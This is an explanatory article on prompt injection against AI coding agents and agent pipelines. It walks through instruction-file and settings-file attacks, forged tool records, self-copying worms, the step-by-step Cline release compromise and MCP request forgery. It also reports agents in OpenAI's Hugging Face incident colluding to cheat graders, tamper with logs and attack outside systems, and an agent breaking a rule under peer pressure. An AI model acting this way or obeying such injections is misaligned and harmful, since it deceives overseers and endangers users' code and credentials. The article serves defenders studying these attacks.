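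GitInject's results for the same kind of text look better. Apart from the attack on the owner's bill, six of the nine models in the main comparison refused every attack that arrived in a description or an issue. Part of the difference may be that Guan's first report dates from 2025 and that he tailored his injections to particular products. The clearest failure at this level in GitInject was Cline's assistant, running the old and small GPT-4o mini. It answered anyone who mentioned it in a comment, and an issue disguised as a routine diagnostic request led it to publish a list of the owner's private projects. Isbarov and colleagues recommend letting only a project's members call such an assistant.

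They also recommend a one-line fix for every project, whether or not it uses AI. GitHub's standard step for fetching a project's code leaves the workflow token in the project folder by default, where an agent can read it. Turning that off stopped three of the nine attacks that arrived by pull request and affected none of five ordinary review tasks.

In August, researchers from Novee Security presented further attacks at the Black Hat conference, this time on the AI companies' own GitHub projects. An issue sent to Anthropic's project led Claude Code to run the attacker's code and exposed GitHub and Anthropic credentials, according to eSecurity Planet's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* (2026). Anthropic issued several patches before it assigned the flaw CVE-2026-54316. SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues* mentions a later flaw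 that let data out again after one route had been blocked.

### Instruction files from an unmerged change

At ambient-code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 twice refused to follow an instruction file that hackerbot-claw had altered. GitInject shows that projects cannot count on such refusals.

In the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google workflows, the program that runs the model loads the contributor's file as operator guidance, as if the project's owner had written it. It does this before the model looks at the change, so unapproved text reaches the model with more authority than a comment would have.

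Isbarov and colleagues measured how much this authority matters by putting the same instructions in an instruction file and in a pull request description. They tested two attacks on each of the seven models for which an instruction file attack had already succeeded. In ten of the 14 comparisons, the attack worked in the file but failed in the description. They then had another model reword two of the attacks ten times each and tested the results on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Every version in an instruction file worked, and every version in a description failed.

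One pair of attacks shows how little the agent has to do. The pull request added a plausible security module with a subtle weakness (a comparison whose timing could reveal a secret) and an instruction file telling the reviewer that another team dealt with such comparisons. Claude reported the weakness when the file was absent, but when it was present, Claude reported only minor matters and wrote that the module handled its comparisons properly. The agent used no forbidden tool and leaked nothing, and the review would have looked ordinary to a maintainer even though it omitted the weakness.

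For this reason, Isbarov and colleagues call the most serious flaws structural. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 refused both attacks, so the choice of model still matters. But Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most capable Google model they tested, complied with both, and even after a refusal the attacker's file stays in its privileged place for the next attempt. A moderate request in a well-written file must be very hard to distinguish from a real project rule, but their claim that a model cannot tell an attacker's file from one the owner wrote is too strong, given that two models refused.

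The researchers repeated two of the attacks on GitLab and Hugging Face, which also host code, using workflows they had written. Both attacks worked in every run when placed in an instruction file. On Hugging Face, credential theft also worked when placed in an ordinary description. The researchers suspect the agent there gives instruction files and descriptions equal authority, but they did not check.

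The theft of the Gemini key applies only to projects that have chosen to let Google's workflow use their secrets when reviewing a stranger's change. Isbarov and colleagues changed one setting to allow this, an option Google documents with a security warning.

The most direct repair is to keep contributors' instruction files away from the reviewer. The researchers deleted all Markdown files (the text format used by CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md) before the agent started, and three of the nine pull request attacks still worked. The deletion also broke one of the five ordinary tasks, since a reviewer sometimes has to read documentation. Adding the token repair and a shorter list of tools left two working attacks. When the reviewer was also limited to trusted authors' changes, all nine attacks failed, but it could then do only three of its five ordinary tasks, and outside contributors got no review.

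Deleting Markdown files may not be enough for long, because agents now also take instructions from other kinds of file, and providers keep adding more. Isbarov and colleagues told GitHub, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google about the attacks before releasing them. They list no patches and warn that any of their results may have changed since.

The exposure could be large. In September 2026, about 30,300 workflow files on GitHub mentioned Anthropic's Claude Code Action, 2,200 mentioned OpenAI's equivalent and 1,600 mentioned Google's, though a project that mentions one of these tools does not necessarily use the vulnerable settings.

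A settings file can be worse than an instruction file because it may work without the model following any injected instructions. The security company Tenable (2026) found that Claude Code Action loaded a settings file from an unmerged pull request. The file named extra programs for Claude to use. Once somebody with the right permissions started the action, it launched the attacker's program with access to all the workflow's secrets. Tenable reported this on 12 February, and an automated reply the next day classed it as a configuration issue rather than a vulnerability. Anthropic later fixed it in version 1.0.78.

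Google's agent, Gemini CLI, had a similar flaw, which Novee Security included in its August talk. A settings file in the project could run commands on the server before the agent's sandbox started. The flaw, CVE-2026-12537, received the maximum severity score of 10. According to PointGuard AI's *GitHub Issues Turn AI Coding Agents Against CI/CD* (2026), it affected Gemini CLI before version 0.39.1 and the matching GitHub component before 0.1.22.

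### Accounts marked as bots

By default, Claude Code Action is meant to start only for people who have permission to change the project. *Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, 2026) reports that its permission check let through every account that GitHub marks as a bot, whatever the account's permissions.

GitHub gives this mark to apps, which are programs registered to act on the site. Anyone can register an app, and an app can open issues and pull requests on a public project that has never installed it. A stranger's app could therefore start a workflow that its owner believed only trusted people could reach, and expose Claude to an injection. Trusting apps had seemed reasonable because a project's administrators normally choose which ones to install.

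RyotaK, a researcher at GMO Flatt Security, found that such an injection could make Claude reveal credentials that the attacker could exchange for permission to change the project. Claude Code Action's own project ran a workflow of this type, so an attacker could have altered the action, and the change would have spread to the projects that depend on it. RyotaK reported the gap on 12 January 2026, and Anthropic closed it on 16 January by refusing apps by default. The article was published on 1 June.

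The gap matters more when the attacker is an agent. Software often acts on GitHub through a registered app, so an attacking agent could easily have had the kind of account that the check accepted. The check would have rejected a human stranger with an ordinary account. The bot mark shows that software runs the account, but not who controls the software or where its text comes from. Even a bot run in good faith can carry an injection, for example by copying customers' complaints into new issues.

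Refusing apps does not keep agents out, either, because the repaired check relies on the type of account, and an agent that signs up for an ordinary user account counts as a person. Mythos 5 apparently did this in July, and hackerbot-claw's account seems to have been an ordinary one too. Claude Code Action's older rule, which requires the user to have permission to change the project, would stop such an account.

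Many projects had switched that rule off. Anthropic's example triage workflow let anyone start it, because a triage bot has to read strangers' reports, and projects that copied the example got the same setting. RyotaK reported this on 17 January. At that time the action also posted a summary of its work on a public page, where an injection could make it print secrets. Anthropic turned the summary off by default, limited what some commands could send out and removed secrets from the programs that Claude starts. RyotaK kept finding ways past the fixes, so the work took several rounds between February and April. All the issues in the article were fixed as of version 1.0.94. On 17 February, before the fixes were complete, somebody exploited a similar setting at Cline.

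The open triage workflow could also undermine a well-protected one in the same project. An attacker who stole the triage bot's workflow token could edit other people's issues. When a trusted person opened an issue that called on Claude, the attacker could rewrite it before Claude read it, and Claude would treat the new text as the trusted person's. Anthropic responded by excluding issues and comments edited after the workflow is triggered.

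CodeAnt AI, a company that sells code-security tools, found a gap in that repair in version 1.0.185. When someone started the action by labelling an issue, it checked that person's permission but took the cut-off time from the newest use of the same label, without checking that the same person had applied it. Text added after the approved event could therefore get in.

RyotaK advises against opening the action to everyone, even with narrow permissions. RyotaK also says they have reported around 50 other ways to bypass Claude Code's permission system.

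### Forged records of what the agent has seen

Along with instructions and outside text, an agent's input includes a running record of which tools the agent has used, what each one returned, and who wrote each item. The software around the model produces this record, and the model relies on it to determine which sources to trust and what it has already done.

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, July 2026) showed that a stranger can forge parts of that record. The attacker writes a comment or description that imitates the record's layout. GitHub's tools correctly pass it to the model as one person's text, but the model may read part of it as a separate, genuine entry. The text doesn't need to contain any instructions to the model.

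The researchers tried two forgeries on Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, and both worked on all three agents. In one, a stranger's comment contained what looked like a second comment by a maintainer. When a user asked the agent to apply the maintainer's fix, it ran the stranger's command. In the other, the description of a pull request contained a false record of the agent fetching the code and finding a harmless change. The agent treated this record as its own earlier check of the code, approved the pull request and merged a malicious change.

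The agents asked their users for permission first, which a fully automatic reviewer would not have done, but each request repeated the agent's mistake. In its request, Claude Code described the stranger's command as the maintainer's suggestion.

Checking GitHub's own records would expose a false approval notice like the one Mythos 5 left in July, but Choi and colleagues' second attack makes the agent treat that check as already done. The check is safer in an ordinary script that reads the review status directly from GitHub and blocks the merge unless the change has been approved.

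Forged records got past defences that had stopped nearly all ordinary injections. In a simulated office with email, banking and similar tools, 0.2% of 935 attacks that gave instructions to GPT-5.2 succeeded, compared with 49.1% of 108 attacks that forged data. A filter trained to spot injected instructions detected none of the 108, presumably because they contained nothing that looked like an order. Choi and colleagues also asked six models simple questions about records like those that GitHub and email services return, such as who wrote the first comment. The models gave the attacker's answer in 31% to 43% of cases.

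SQL injection is easier to prevent because a database accepts only exact punctuation, so a program can neutralise the few characters that matter. Language models are less strict, and forgeries with the wrong punctuation worked about as well as those with the right punctuation. Removing every suspicious character reduced the attacks' success rate on the simple questions to 3% or less. But it also removed parts of ordinary text, such as web addresses, and the models' accuracy on harmless questions fell from above 80% to about 70%.

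A simpler fix is to add a random code that an attacker cannot guess to the labels in the record. In the simulated office, this reduced the attacks' success rate to 28.7% and hardly affected ordinary work. Most of the attacks that still worked added a false item to a list, such as an extra payment, which the agent counted with the rest. Only a strict system for tracking where each piece of data came from stopped every attack, but it reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 86.5% to 36.5%. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google acknowledged the researchers' reports, but Choi and colleagues list no patches.

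### Readers outside code

AI reviewers in other fields have been targeted with the same trick, but the known attackers there are people. In July 2025, the newspaper Nikkei Asia reported finding 17 research papers with instructions for AI reviewers to give a favourable review, hidden in white text or in type too small to notice. The papers' lead authors worked at 14 institutions in eight countries. A reviewer who gave such a paper to a chatbot was assuming that the chatbot would read the same text a person sees.

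A professor at Waseda University in Tokyo, who co-wrote a paper containing hidden instructions, defended the practice as a trap for lazy reviewers who leave their work to AI. The organisers of ICML, a large machine-learning conference, considered it misconduct to hide instructions to get a better review. A journal can check for hidden text before a model reads a paper, but this would not catch an instruction in plain sight.

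Job applicants can do something similar with a CV. Choi and colleagues mention a study of CVs with hidden text, such as invented work experience, meant to influence automated screening. A filter that looks for orders would probably miss an invented job, because it is false information rather than an order.

Malware writers have begun to target AI scanners. In June 2025, the security company Check Point described a malware sample containing an instruction for any language model examining it to report that it had found nothing harmful. The attack relied on the scanner treating part of the file as an instruction. Check Point tried the sample on two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, and neither followed the instruction. The program looked unfinished, and nothing indicated that an AI agent had come up with the message. Operators can limit the damage from a better attempt by never letting a model's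 verdict alone clear a file that other checks have flagged.

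## How an injection passes from one agent to the next

An injection can do harm even if the first agent that reads it has no dangerous powers. Suppose the maintainer of the recipe app adds a second agent, which fixes bugs. She doesn't trust strangers, so she tells the new agent to ignore what they write and to take its work only from the triage bot's notes. A stranger opens an issue containing an injection. The triage bot summarises the issue in a note and includes the injected sentence. The fixing agent follows that sentence when it reads the note, although it would have ignored it in the issue.

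The triage bot in this example repeated some of the stranger's text, as a summary normally does, without obeying it. But that text now appears under the bot's name. In a chained injection, the first reader repeats, stores or acts on the text, and the next reader trusts the result more because it comes from an insider.

Injected text can pass between agents in messages, such as notes, comments and emails. It can also be stored in a file, or in the memory that an agent keeps between tasks, until another agent loads it. Alternatively, the first agent can run the attacker's commands and leave altered software where other parts of the pipeline will use it, in which case the later steps need no language model. One agent may offer several of these routes, since pipeline agents can post comments that every contributor sees and, as Isbarov and colleagues note, can sometimes start further workflows.

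### Prompts that copy themselves

Researchers first studied such chains as a new kind of computer worm, a program that copies itself from one machine to the next. In 2024, Cohen and colleagues built Morris II, which targeted email assistants that find old messages relevant to the one they are answering and add them to the model's input. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) divides the text of Morris II into three parts. The first is meant to take priority over the assistant's own instructions, the second tells the assistant to reproduce the text in its answer, and the third carries out the harmful task, such as copying private details from the victim's mail.

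An email assistant can spread an injection if it treats its stored mail as safe, because anyone can add to that store by sending a message. The assistant files the malicious message automatically, retrieves it later while writing a reply, and includes its text in the reply. The recipient's assistant may then do the same. Requiring users to approve each reply would let them break the chain if they noticed something odd.

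Cohen and colleagues tested the worm in a closed system with 2,000 emails from 20 employees of the energy company Enron. In one set-up, about one in five of the generated messages compromised a new assistant. At that rate, an infected assistant that wrote to ten vulnerable assistants would infect two of them on average, and each of those could infect two more. This calculation assumes that every recipient uses an assistant that files and retrieves mail by itself. *Compositional Threat Analysis* stresses that the study showed such a worm was feasible but did not observe one spreading through public email.

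*Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) applied the idea to teams of agents that pass work to one another. Each agent treated a teammate's message as containing only that teammate's work. Injections that copied themselves did better in most scenarios than those that did not, and led to data theft and malicious actions. Lee and Tiwari proposed tagging messages to show that another agent wrote them, which greatly reduced infections when combined with other defences. They mostly tested simple teams and had only preliminary results for Claude. They also note that the attack text is often visible in the agents' messages, so someone could spot it.

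*Responsible Development of Offensive AI* (2025) repeated the Morris II attack on Falcon3, an open model released in December 2024, and found that it still worked. But Falcon3 is only one model, and the leading models of 2026 refuse far more injections, as Nakibly and Babo's replays showed. The early infection rates are therefore probably higher than a team using those leading models would see.

Microsoft Research ran a test closer to real use, attacking a live internal platform on which more than 100 agents, running different models, each acted for a person. Worms spread from agent to agent over several steps and collected private data on the way. An attacker could also use a trusted agent's reputation to introduce a false claim, and other agents then fabricated convincing evidence for it. Labeling the claim as written by an agent would be little help there, because the other agents already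 knew that and believed it anyway. The attacker could also take over the way the agents checked each other's claims.

### Instructions that wait in files

Many agents keep files of notes and guidance that they load whenever they start work. An injection that gets into one of these files can outlast the conversation it arrived in. *Prompt Injection 2.0* (2025) uses the term "recursive injection" for cases where an injected agent generates further prompts that compromise its own behaviour, sometimes across many later conversations.

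*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) describes a worm that used stored files to spread between different agent frameworks (the software used to build and run agents) without any human action. Each agent treated its own files as safe to follow. An operator could stop this spread by preventing agents from changing the files they take guidance from, though an agent that keeps a memory needs to write to some file.

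*Mind Viruses* (2026) describes an experiment on Clawstagram, a simulated social network for agents. Six agents first filled it with ordinary posts, which often drifted towards consciousness and digital souls. The researchers then tried to evolve posts that would spread by themselves. A post spreads when an agent reads it, copies the idea into its own files, such as SOUL.md, and later writes new posts that pass the idea on. The idea must survive first as a stranger's post and then as the agent's own belief, which the agent has no obvious reason to distrust.

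A project's instruction file can also pass an injection to a coding agent, even if an AI reviewer checks every change before anyone merges it. Ghostcommit, a proof of concept by the academic ASSET Research Group, placed instructions inside an image and added a pointer to that image in AGENTS.md. An AI reviewer that reads only the text of the change sees a reference to an image and has little reason to object. Once someone merges the change, the coding agent reads the file as guidance from the maintainers. According to Malwarebytes' *Ghostcommit attack hides malicious AI instructions in images* (2026), a coding agent followed the hidden instructions during a later task.

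The coding agent trusts the file because it assumes the review covered everything the file points to. Loading the instruction file only from the project's own copy suited ambient-code but would not stop Ghostcommit, because the malicious file is already in that copy when the coding agent starts. The reviewer would have to examine images as well as text, or the project could forbid its coding agents to take instructions from images. If a maintainer had to approve every change to AGENTS.md, they might also question why it pointed to an image.

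### From an issue title to a software release at Cline

The attack on Cline in February 2026 went through shared build resources and reached the public. On 21 December 2025, Cline's maintainers had added a triage bot that ran Claude whenever any GitHub user opened an issue. Adnan Khan, the security researcher who found the flaw, told The Hacker News (2026) that the bot was meant to give new issues a first response and save the maintainers work. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* adds that the bot could run commands and change files, which it didn't need to do to answer issues.

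Khan, in *Clinejection*, traced a path from there to Cline's release credentials:

1. An attacker opens an issue with an injection in the title, and the workflow gives the title to Claude.
2. Claude follows the injection and runs the attacker's commands on the project's runner.
3. The commands put altered files in a cache, where GitHub workflows store material so that later workflows need not fetch it again.
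4. The workflows that publish Cline's nightly test versions take the altered files from the cache and run them, which exposes the publishing credentials.
5. The attacker uses those credentials to publish a version of Cline that ordinary users will install.

On 17 February, somebody published an unauthorised version, 2.3.0, on npm, a public service programmers use to install packages. Installing it also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent with full access to the user's machine. The version stayed up for about eight hours. The figure in the title of *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) comes from a count of about 4,000 downloads. The number of machines may have been smaller, because one machine can download a package more than once.

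At Cline, only the second step required a language model to follow an injection. The cache and the release workflows then ran as usual, with no model that might have detected the attack. If each model had a one-in-two chance of complying, an attack that needed three models in a row to comply would work about one time in eight, compared with one in two for an attack that needed only one.

| Link | What Cline wrongly trusted | Control that would have broken the link |
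|---|---|---|
| From the issue title to the bot | A title from any GitHub user | Have a maintainer look at an issue before the bot reads it |
| From the bot to the runner | The bot's judgement about which commands to run | Give the bot tools for labels and replies only |
| From the runner to the release workflows | Files in a shared cache | Build releases from fresh files, away from any cache that the triage workflow can reach |
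| From the release workflows to the credentials | All the code that runs during a nightly build | Keep the credentials out of the build and give them only to a separate publishing step |
| From the credentials to the public | Anyone who held a nightly credential | Use credentials for nightly versions that cannot publish the main one, and have a person approve each release |

The first control removes much of the reason for having a triage bot, but the others would hardly have affected the bot's ordinary work. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) finds no single technique new and considers the attack notable for how it combined known weaknesses.

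Cline also had time to act. According to *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, Khan had privately reported the flaw on 1 January and Cline had not responded. An attacker came across Khan's test of the flaw before he went public on 9 February. Khan also gives 9 February as the end of the vulnerable period, and Cline has removed the workflow. So the attacker presumably stole the credential by that date and found that it still worked eight days later. If so, Cline could have prevented the release by cancelling every exposed credential on 9 February.

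The security notice that SafeDep cites confirms that an unauthorised party obtained a publishing credential. The account of how the issue title led to that credential comes mainly from Khan's investigation. Snyk calls the attacker an unknown actor, so a person may well have written the title, but an agent could have done so just as easily, since it only had to open an issue.

### Trust between agents inside a company

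Agents in a company often reach tools and data through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI systems to other software. Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent researcher, argued in May 2026 that combining MCP with other agent standards creates a weakness he calls protocol pivoting. An attacker gets in through one standard and exploits the trust that agents using another standard place in the result.

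The French article *Le Model Context Protocol (MCP), utilisé pour les communications entre agents IA* gives the example of a helper agent, such as a translator, with weak or no filters. The helper receives malicious text and passes it to the next agent as an ordinary task. By default, agents trust any other agent inside the company, so the next agent carries out the task. The fixing agent in the recipe app made the same mistake. Each standard protects its own entry point, but nobody checks the handover between them.

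In October, Mohiuddin announced that Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, France's digital directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang had each fixed a flaw he had reported. *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an older flaw called server-side request forgery. In it, an MCP server fetches whatever is at an address supplied by an agent, without checking where the address leads. Whoever steers the agent can then use the server to reach internal company systems that outsiders cannot contact directly.

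JPMorgan's server had two tools for fetching documents. One checked each address against a list of approved sites, but the other fetched any address it received. The flaw in Google's database tool was more serious, scoring 8 out of 10. Google fixed it by checking addresses against lists of permitted and forbidden ranges. The French article also describes a flaw at the security company Rapid7, but that flaw scored only 2.7.

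Mohiuddin predicted in May that teams with no code or owner in common would make the same mistake, and he regards the five repairs as confirmation. They support the view that builders of MCP servers trust agents too readily. But he chose where to look, and five cases cannot show how common the flaw is without a count of the servers he examined. The repairs also do not confirm the French article's claim that in every case an attacker could get one agent to pass malicious instructions to others. Stanciuc describes a flaw between an agent and a server, which can do harm with a single agent. Mohiuddin's proposal for security guidance, *MCP Security Considerations* (2026), says that he had tried his detection tool only on test examples and not yet on systems in use.

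Markus Vervier of the security company X41 D-Sec, who has also studied attacks on MCP, objects to the new name "protocol pivoting". According to the Russian article *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP*, he considers the technique essentially a form of prompt injection. According to an analysis quoted in the French article, the underlying flaws are old and their fixes have not changed in 20 years, but the name Mohiuddin gave the technique may get defenders to act.

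Vervier seems right about how the attack begins, and the repairs at Google and JPMorgan needed no new theory. The handover between agents still matters to defenders, because a filter that checks only what strangers send to the second agent will miss text that arrives from the first. The quoted analysis recommends treating everything a model passes to a tool as if a stranger on the internet had sent it. The same rule would work between agents, though checking every request from another agent would make working together less convenient.

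### The message board in the Hugging Face incident

Agents can also lead each other to misbehave when nobody has planted an injection. OpenAI's agents did so before and during their attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. They were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, and each was supposed to work alone in a sealed environment. But the environments shared a store of software packages, and the agents found a way to leave messages in it. As at Cline, a shared build resource connected systems that their operators thought were separate.

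Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the board between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours they had a cheat that worked throughout the test. They then spent days working together on ways to make the scoring program accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a “Warning Shot” to the World*, the agents sent over 70,000 messages, and more than 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

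Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board, and those on call decided that the test could continue. According to OpenAI's timeline, the company had rebuilt the package store, cancelled the agents' credentials and tightened access on 8 July, but an agent set up a new board in the store the same day. The agents could still both write to and read from the store. Removing that shared access would have broken the link between them, whatever their messages contained.

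OpenAI lists "agents adopting goals from one another" among the four causes of the incident. A published message quoted by Check Point's Viljami Laurmaa gives some idea of how this may have worked. The agent that wrote it recognised that attacking outside systems went beyond the test, but decided to continue because the task was impossible and its peers were doing it.

Calling this prompt injection stretches the term, because the agents reading the messages had the same task as the agents writing them. The same was true in the British tests, where an agent left messages for later ones. The 70,000 messages also don't prove that the agents changed each other's minds about what was allowed, because agents built on similar models and stuck on similar problems might have reached the same decision on their own.

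A simulated research conference at Google DeepMind gives clearer evidence that a method can spread. Renascence's *Deepmind put 100 AI agents in a room* reports that 100 agents were proving mathematical conjectures together when one found a loophole in the grading. Within 27 minutes, the agents had "solved" every remaining problem with fake proofs. Some agents objected and organised protests and boycotts, but they had no power to enforce the rules. However, the agents that copied the cheat may have done so because they learned that it worked, regardless of how many others were using it.

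Many operators want their agents to talk to each other, so they can't simply forbid it. Hugging Face, for example, lets people add their agents to projects where the agents coordinate through a shared board. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Fortune (2026) that he was "not so surprised" by what OpenAI's agents had done.

### Teammates who change their minds

Laurmaa's *AI agents fall for peer group pressure* describes an experiment in which Check Point tried to measure the influence of peers directly. An AI agent had to write a report for a finance team, but the report needed a file from a folder that the agent's instructions forbade it to open. The agent could obey only by saying it was blocked and asking for help.

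Before each step, the agent read a board with updates from ten teammates. The researchers wrote all the teammates' messages in advance, so they could repeat each version of the test hundreds of times and change one thing at a time. They counted a violation whenever the agent opened the folder. In some versions, the teammates argued for breaking the rule. In others, teammates agreed to obey the rule, then reported that they had reconsidered and opened the folder, without asking the agent to do the same. The baseline in the table is the violation rate in the same series of tests without that pressure.

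| What the teammates did | Violations | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Insisted that the restriction no longer applied | 11% | 33% |
| Argued that the benefit outweighed the cost | 9% | 33% |
| Asked the agent to return a favour | 17% | 33% |
| One teammate reversed course | 48% | 33% |
| Four teammates reversed course | 74% | 44% |
| Eight teammates reversed course | 98% | 44% |

Arguments made the agent follow the rule more closely. When a teammate pressed it, the agent replied that the rule was "categorical", and it seems to have recognised the pressure as something to resist. The reversals contained no request that it could refuse, so a filter that looks for injected instructions would probably have let them through, as one did with all of Choi and colleagues' forged data.

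The percentages do not measure how often agents would break rules in ordinary work. The researchers adjusted the scenario until the agent broke the rule about half the time, so they could see influence in either direction. An agent that refused more firmly to begin with might be influenced much less. They tested only one model, which Laurmaa does not name, in one invented office. Check Point also has a commercial interest in the results, because it sells products for controlling agents. In a follow-up, messages from agents that had really broken the rule had as much influence as the scripted ones, which reduces the concern that the scripting produced the effect.

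It is also unclear why the reversals worked. Laurmaa compares them with Solomon Asch's experiments, in which people went along with a majority that was plainly wrong. But he suggests that the agent may instead have taken the change of mind as a sign of new information. That seems plausible, because when the agent did explain a violation, it cited an unverified message saying that the restriction had been lifted. If eight colleagues who had promised to obey a rule all started ignoring it, a sensible person might suspect that the rule had changed. A test in which the teammates reversed course while confirming that the rule still applied would help separate the two explanations.

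Other studies suggest that agents are influenced by majorities and rank more generally. In experiments described by PsyPost, researchers gave each agent in a group one of two meaningless opinions, represented by random letters, and the agents tended to adopt the more popular one. They had nothing to lose by following the majority, so this is weaker evidence about breaking rules. Science News' *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates* reports that lower-status agents were easier to persuade than higher-status ones and more likely to comply with harmful requests. An attacker might therefore gain more by taking over a supervising agent than one of its helpers.

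Such influence may be hard to find afterwards. Check Point's agent broke the rule more than 400 times after at least one teammate had reversed course, but it never cited a teammate as the reason. In about 90% of those cases it gave no explanation. The public message from the Hugging Face incident may therefore be unusual, because its author mentioned its peers. Laurmaa recommends recording the messages each agent received before it acted, and their order, because the agent's own log may show only that it opened the folder.

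## The first view: train the reading agent to ignore injected instructions

If Cline's triage bot had refused to follow the instructions injected in the issue title, the attack could not have continued by that route. Supporters of the first view want agents to refuse so reliably that a pipeline's other weaknesses rarely matter.

The case for this view is strong. Better training protects every project that uses the model, including those whose maintainers have never heard of prompt injection. It also improves the only part of the system that can interpret a bug report. Unlike a simple filter, a model can recognize that a request for a workflow token doesn't belong in a crash report. Refusals have already worked in practice, as Claude turned down all four of hackerbot-claw's known injections.

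Newer models also resist injected instructions much better. VentureBeat compared several Claude models on Anthropic's test of agents that use a web browser. Without added safeguards, 50.7% of attempts succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 31.5% against the later Claude Opus 4.8. With safeguards, Claude Opus 5 resisted the attacks in all 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, called Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet" (quoted in Willison, 2026) and said this excited him more than the model's other test scores.

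### How the training works

The software around a model labels each part of its input as the operator's standing instructions, the user's messages, or tool output, such as a web page or a file. The model receives all of this as one sequence of tokens, so the labels have an effect only if the model has been trained to treat each part according to its label.

Developers therefore train models to rank the parts of their input by source. Wallace and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI set out this approach in *The Instruction Hierarchy*. The operator's instructions rank highest, the user's come next, and text from tools ranks lowest. When instructions conflict, the model should follow the higher-ranked one.

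To teach the ranking, developers need many examples with known right answers. They can take an ordinary task, add an instruction to the lowest-ranked text, and train the model to give the answer it would have given without that instruction. For the recipe app's bot, an example might be the report about the green button with its instruction to apply the "crash" label, where the right answer is still "appearance".

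Developers can also train on pairs of answers. SecAlign pairs each input containing an injection with two answers, one that does the operator's task and one that follows the injection. Training makes the first more likely and the second less likely. Developers can pay people to find new attacks for these examples, or get them from other models.

Another approach is to mark untrusted text more clearly. StruQ, an earlier method from some of the same researchers, puts instructions and data in separate sections, using markers that the software removes from any outside text. It then trains the model to obey only the instruction section. This is the closest that training has come to the fix for SQL injection, but the model has to learn to keep the sections apart, whereas a database is built to do so. Microsoft uses a technique called spotlighting to set untrusted text apart, according to PYMNTS's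 *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. One version puts a special character between the words of the outside text to show the model where that text begins and ends.

A maintainer can help the model apply its training. The recipe bot's workflow pastes each bug report directly beneath the maintainer's instructions, which gives a stranger's text the same authority as hers. Hamsen and colleagues advise projects to save outside text in a file and tell the model to read it. The text then reaches the model as a tool result, the type of input it is trained to trust least.

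Ranking fails when the software gives text the wrong rank. In the GitInject tests, a model that obeyed a stranger's instruction file was applying its ranking correctly, but the software had mislabeled the file. Ranking also helps little against forged records, which contain no instructions.

Developers can't train models to ignore every instruction in a comment or file, because many projects rely on such instructions. The model has to learn which of these instructions match what the operator wants, and an attacker can try to write one that seems to.

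### A public competition with 272,000 attempts

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition that tested 13 models in this way. The security company Gray Swan ran it with AISI, AISI's American counterpart and several AI developers, and published the results in March 2026. Over three weeks, 464 people competing for $40,000 in prizes made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded.

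In each scenario, the agent had an ordinary job and the attacker could put text in one place. In the coding scenarios, this was somewhere an outsider might plausibly write, such as a comment, a configuration file or a pull request description. Attackers could see the whole conversation up to that point and knew exactly which harmful action they had to cause. In most scenarios, they also had to get the agent to hide what it had done in its final answer.

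Every model followed some of the injections, with attack success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Across all the models, the rate was 4.82% for agents using specialised tools, 3.13% for agents operating a computer through its screen, and 2.51% for coding agents. Dziemian and colleagues suspect that coding agents had the lowest rate because the coding scenarios came from real transcripts, which may have resembled the models' safety training.

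These rates are probably too low for an unsupervised triage bot with the same exposure, because the attacker doesn't need to hide anything if nobody reads the bot's answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action about 16% of the time, nearly twice its official rate, and more robust models, such as Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, took it between 1% and 3% of the time. On the other hand, real attackers rarely know as much about their target as the contestants did.

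Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's resistance to injected instructions depends more on its family and training than on its general ability. Scores on a hard science exam did little to predict resistance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 had similar exam scores, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. The most capable model is therefore not necessarily the safest choice for a maintainer.

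But known training methods did not make every model safe. The models tested included SecAlign-70B, a Meta model trained with the SecAlign method. Its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) are openly published, and the open-weight models as a group resisted injected instructions less well than the Claude and GPT models.

### What the system cards report

The competition's models date from 2025. The main evidence on newer models is in their developers' system cards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic ran the injection tests on Fable 5.1, the public version.

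One test used a benchmark that Gray Swan built from its competitions, with 1,804 attacks that had worked on several models, spread over 37 scenarios. An attacker succeeded against Fable 5.1 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% with 15. The rates for Opus 5 were 0.4% and 4.8%. The best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a rate of 9.2% with 15 attempts, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%.

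Most of the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 happened when the model was operating a computer through its screen, which a triage bot doesn't need to do. Given 15 attempts, the attacker succeeded in 0.3% of cases in coding scenarios and 0.0% in scenarios with specialised tools.

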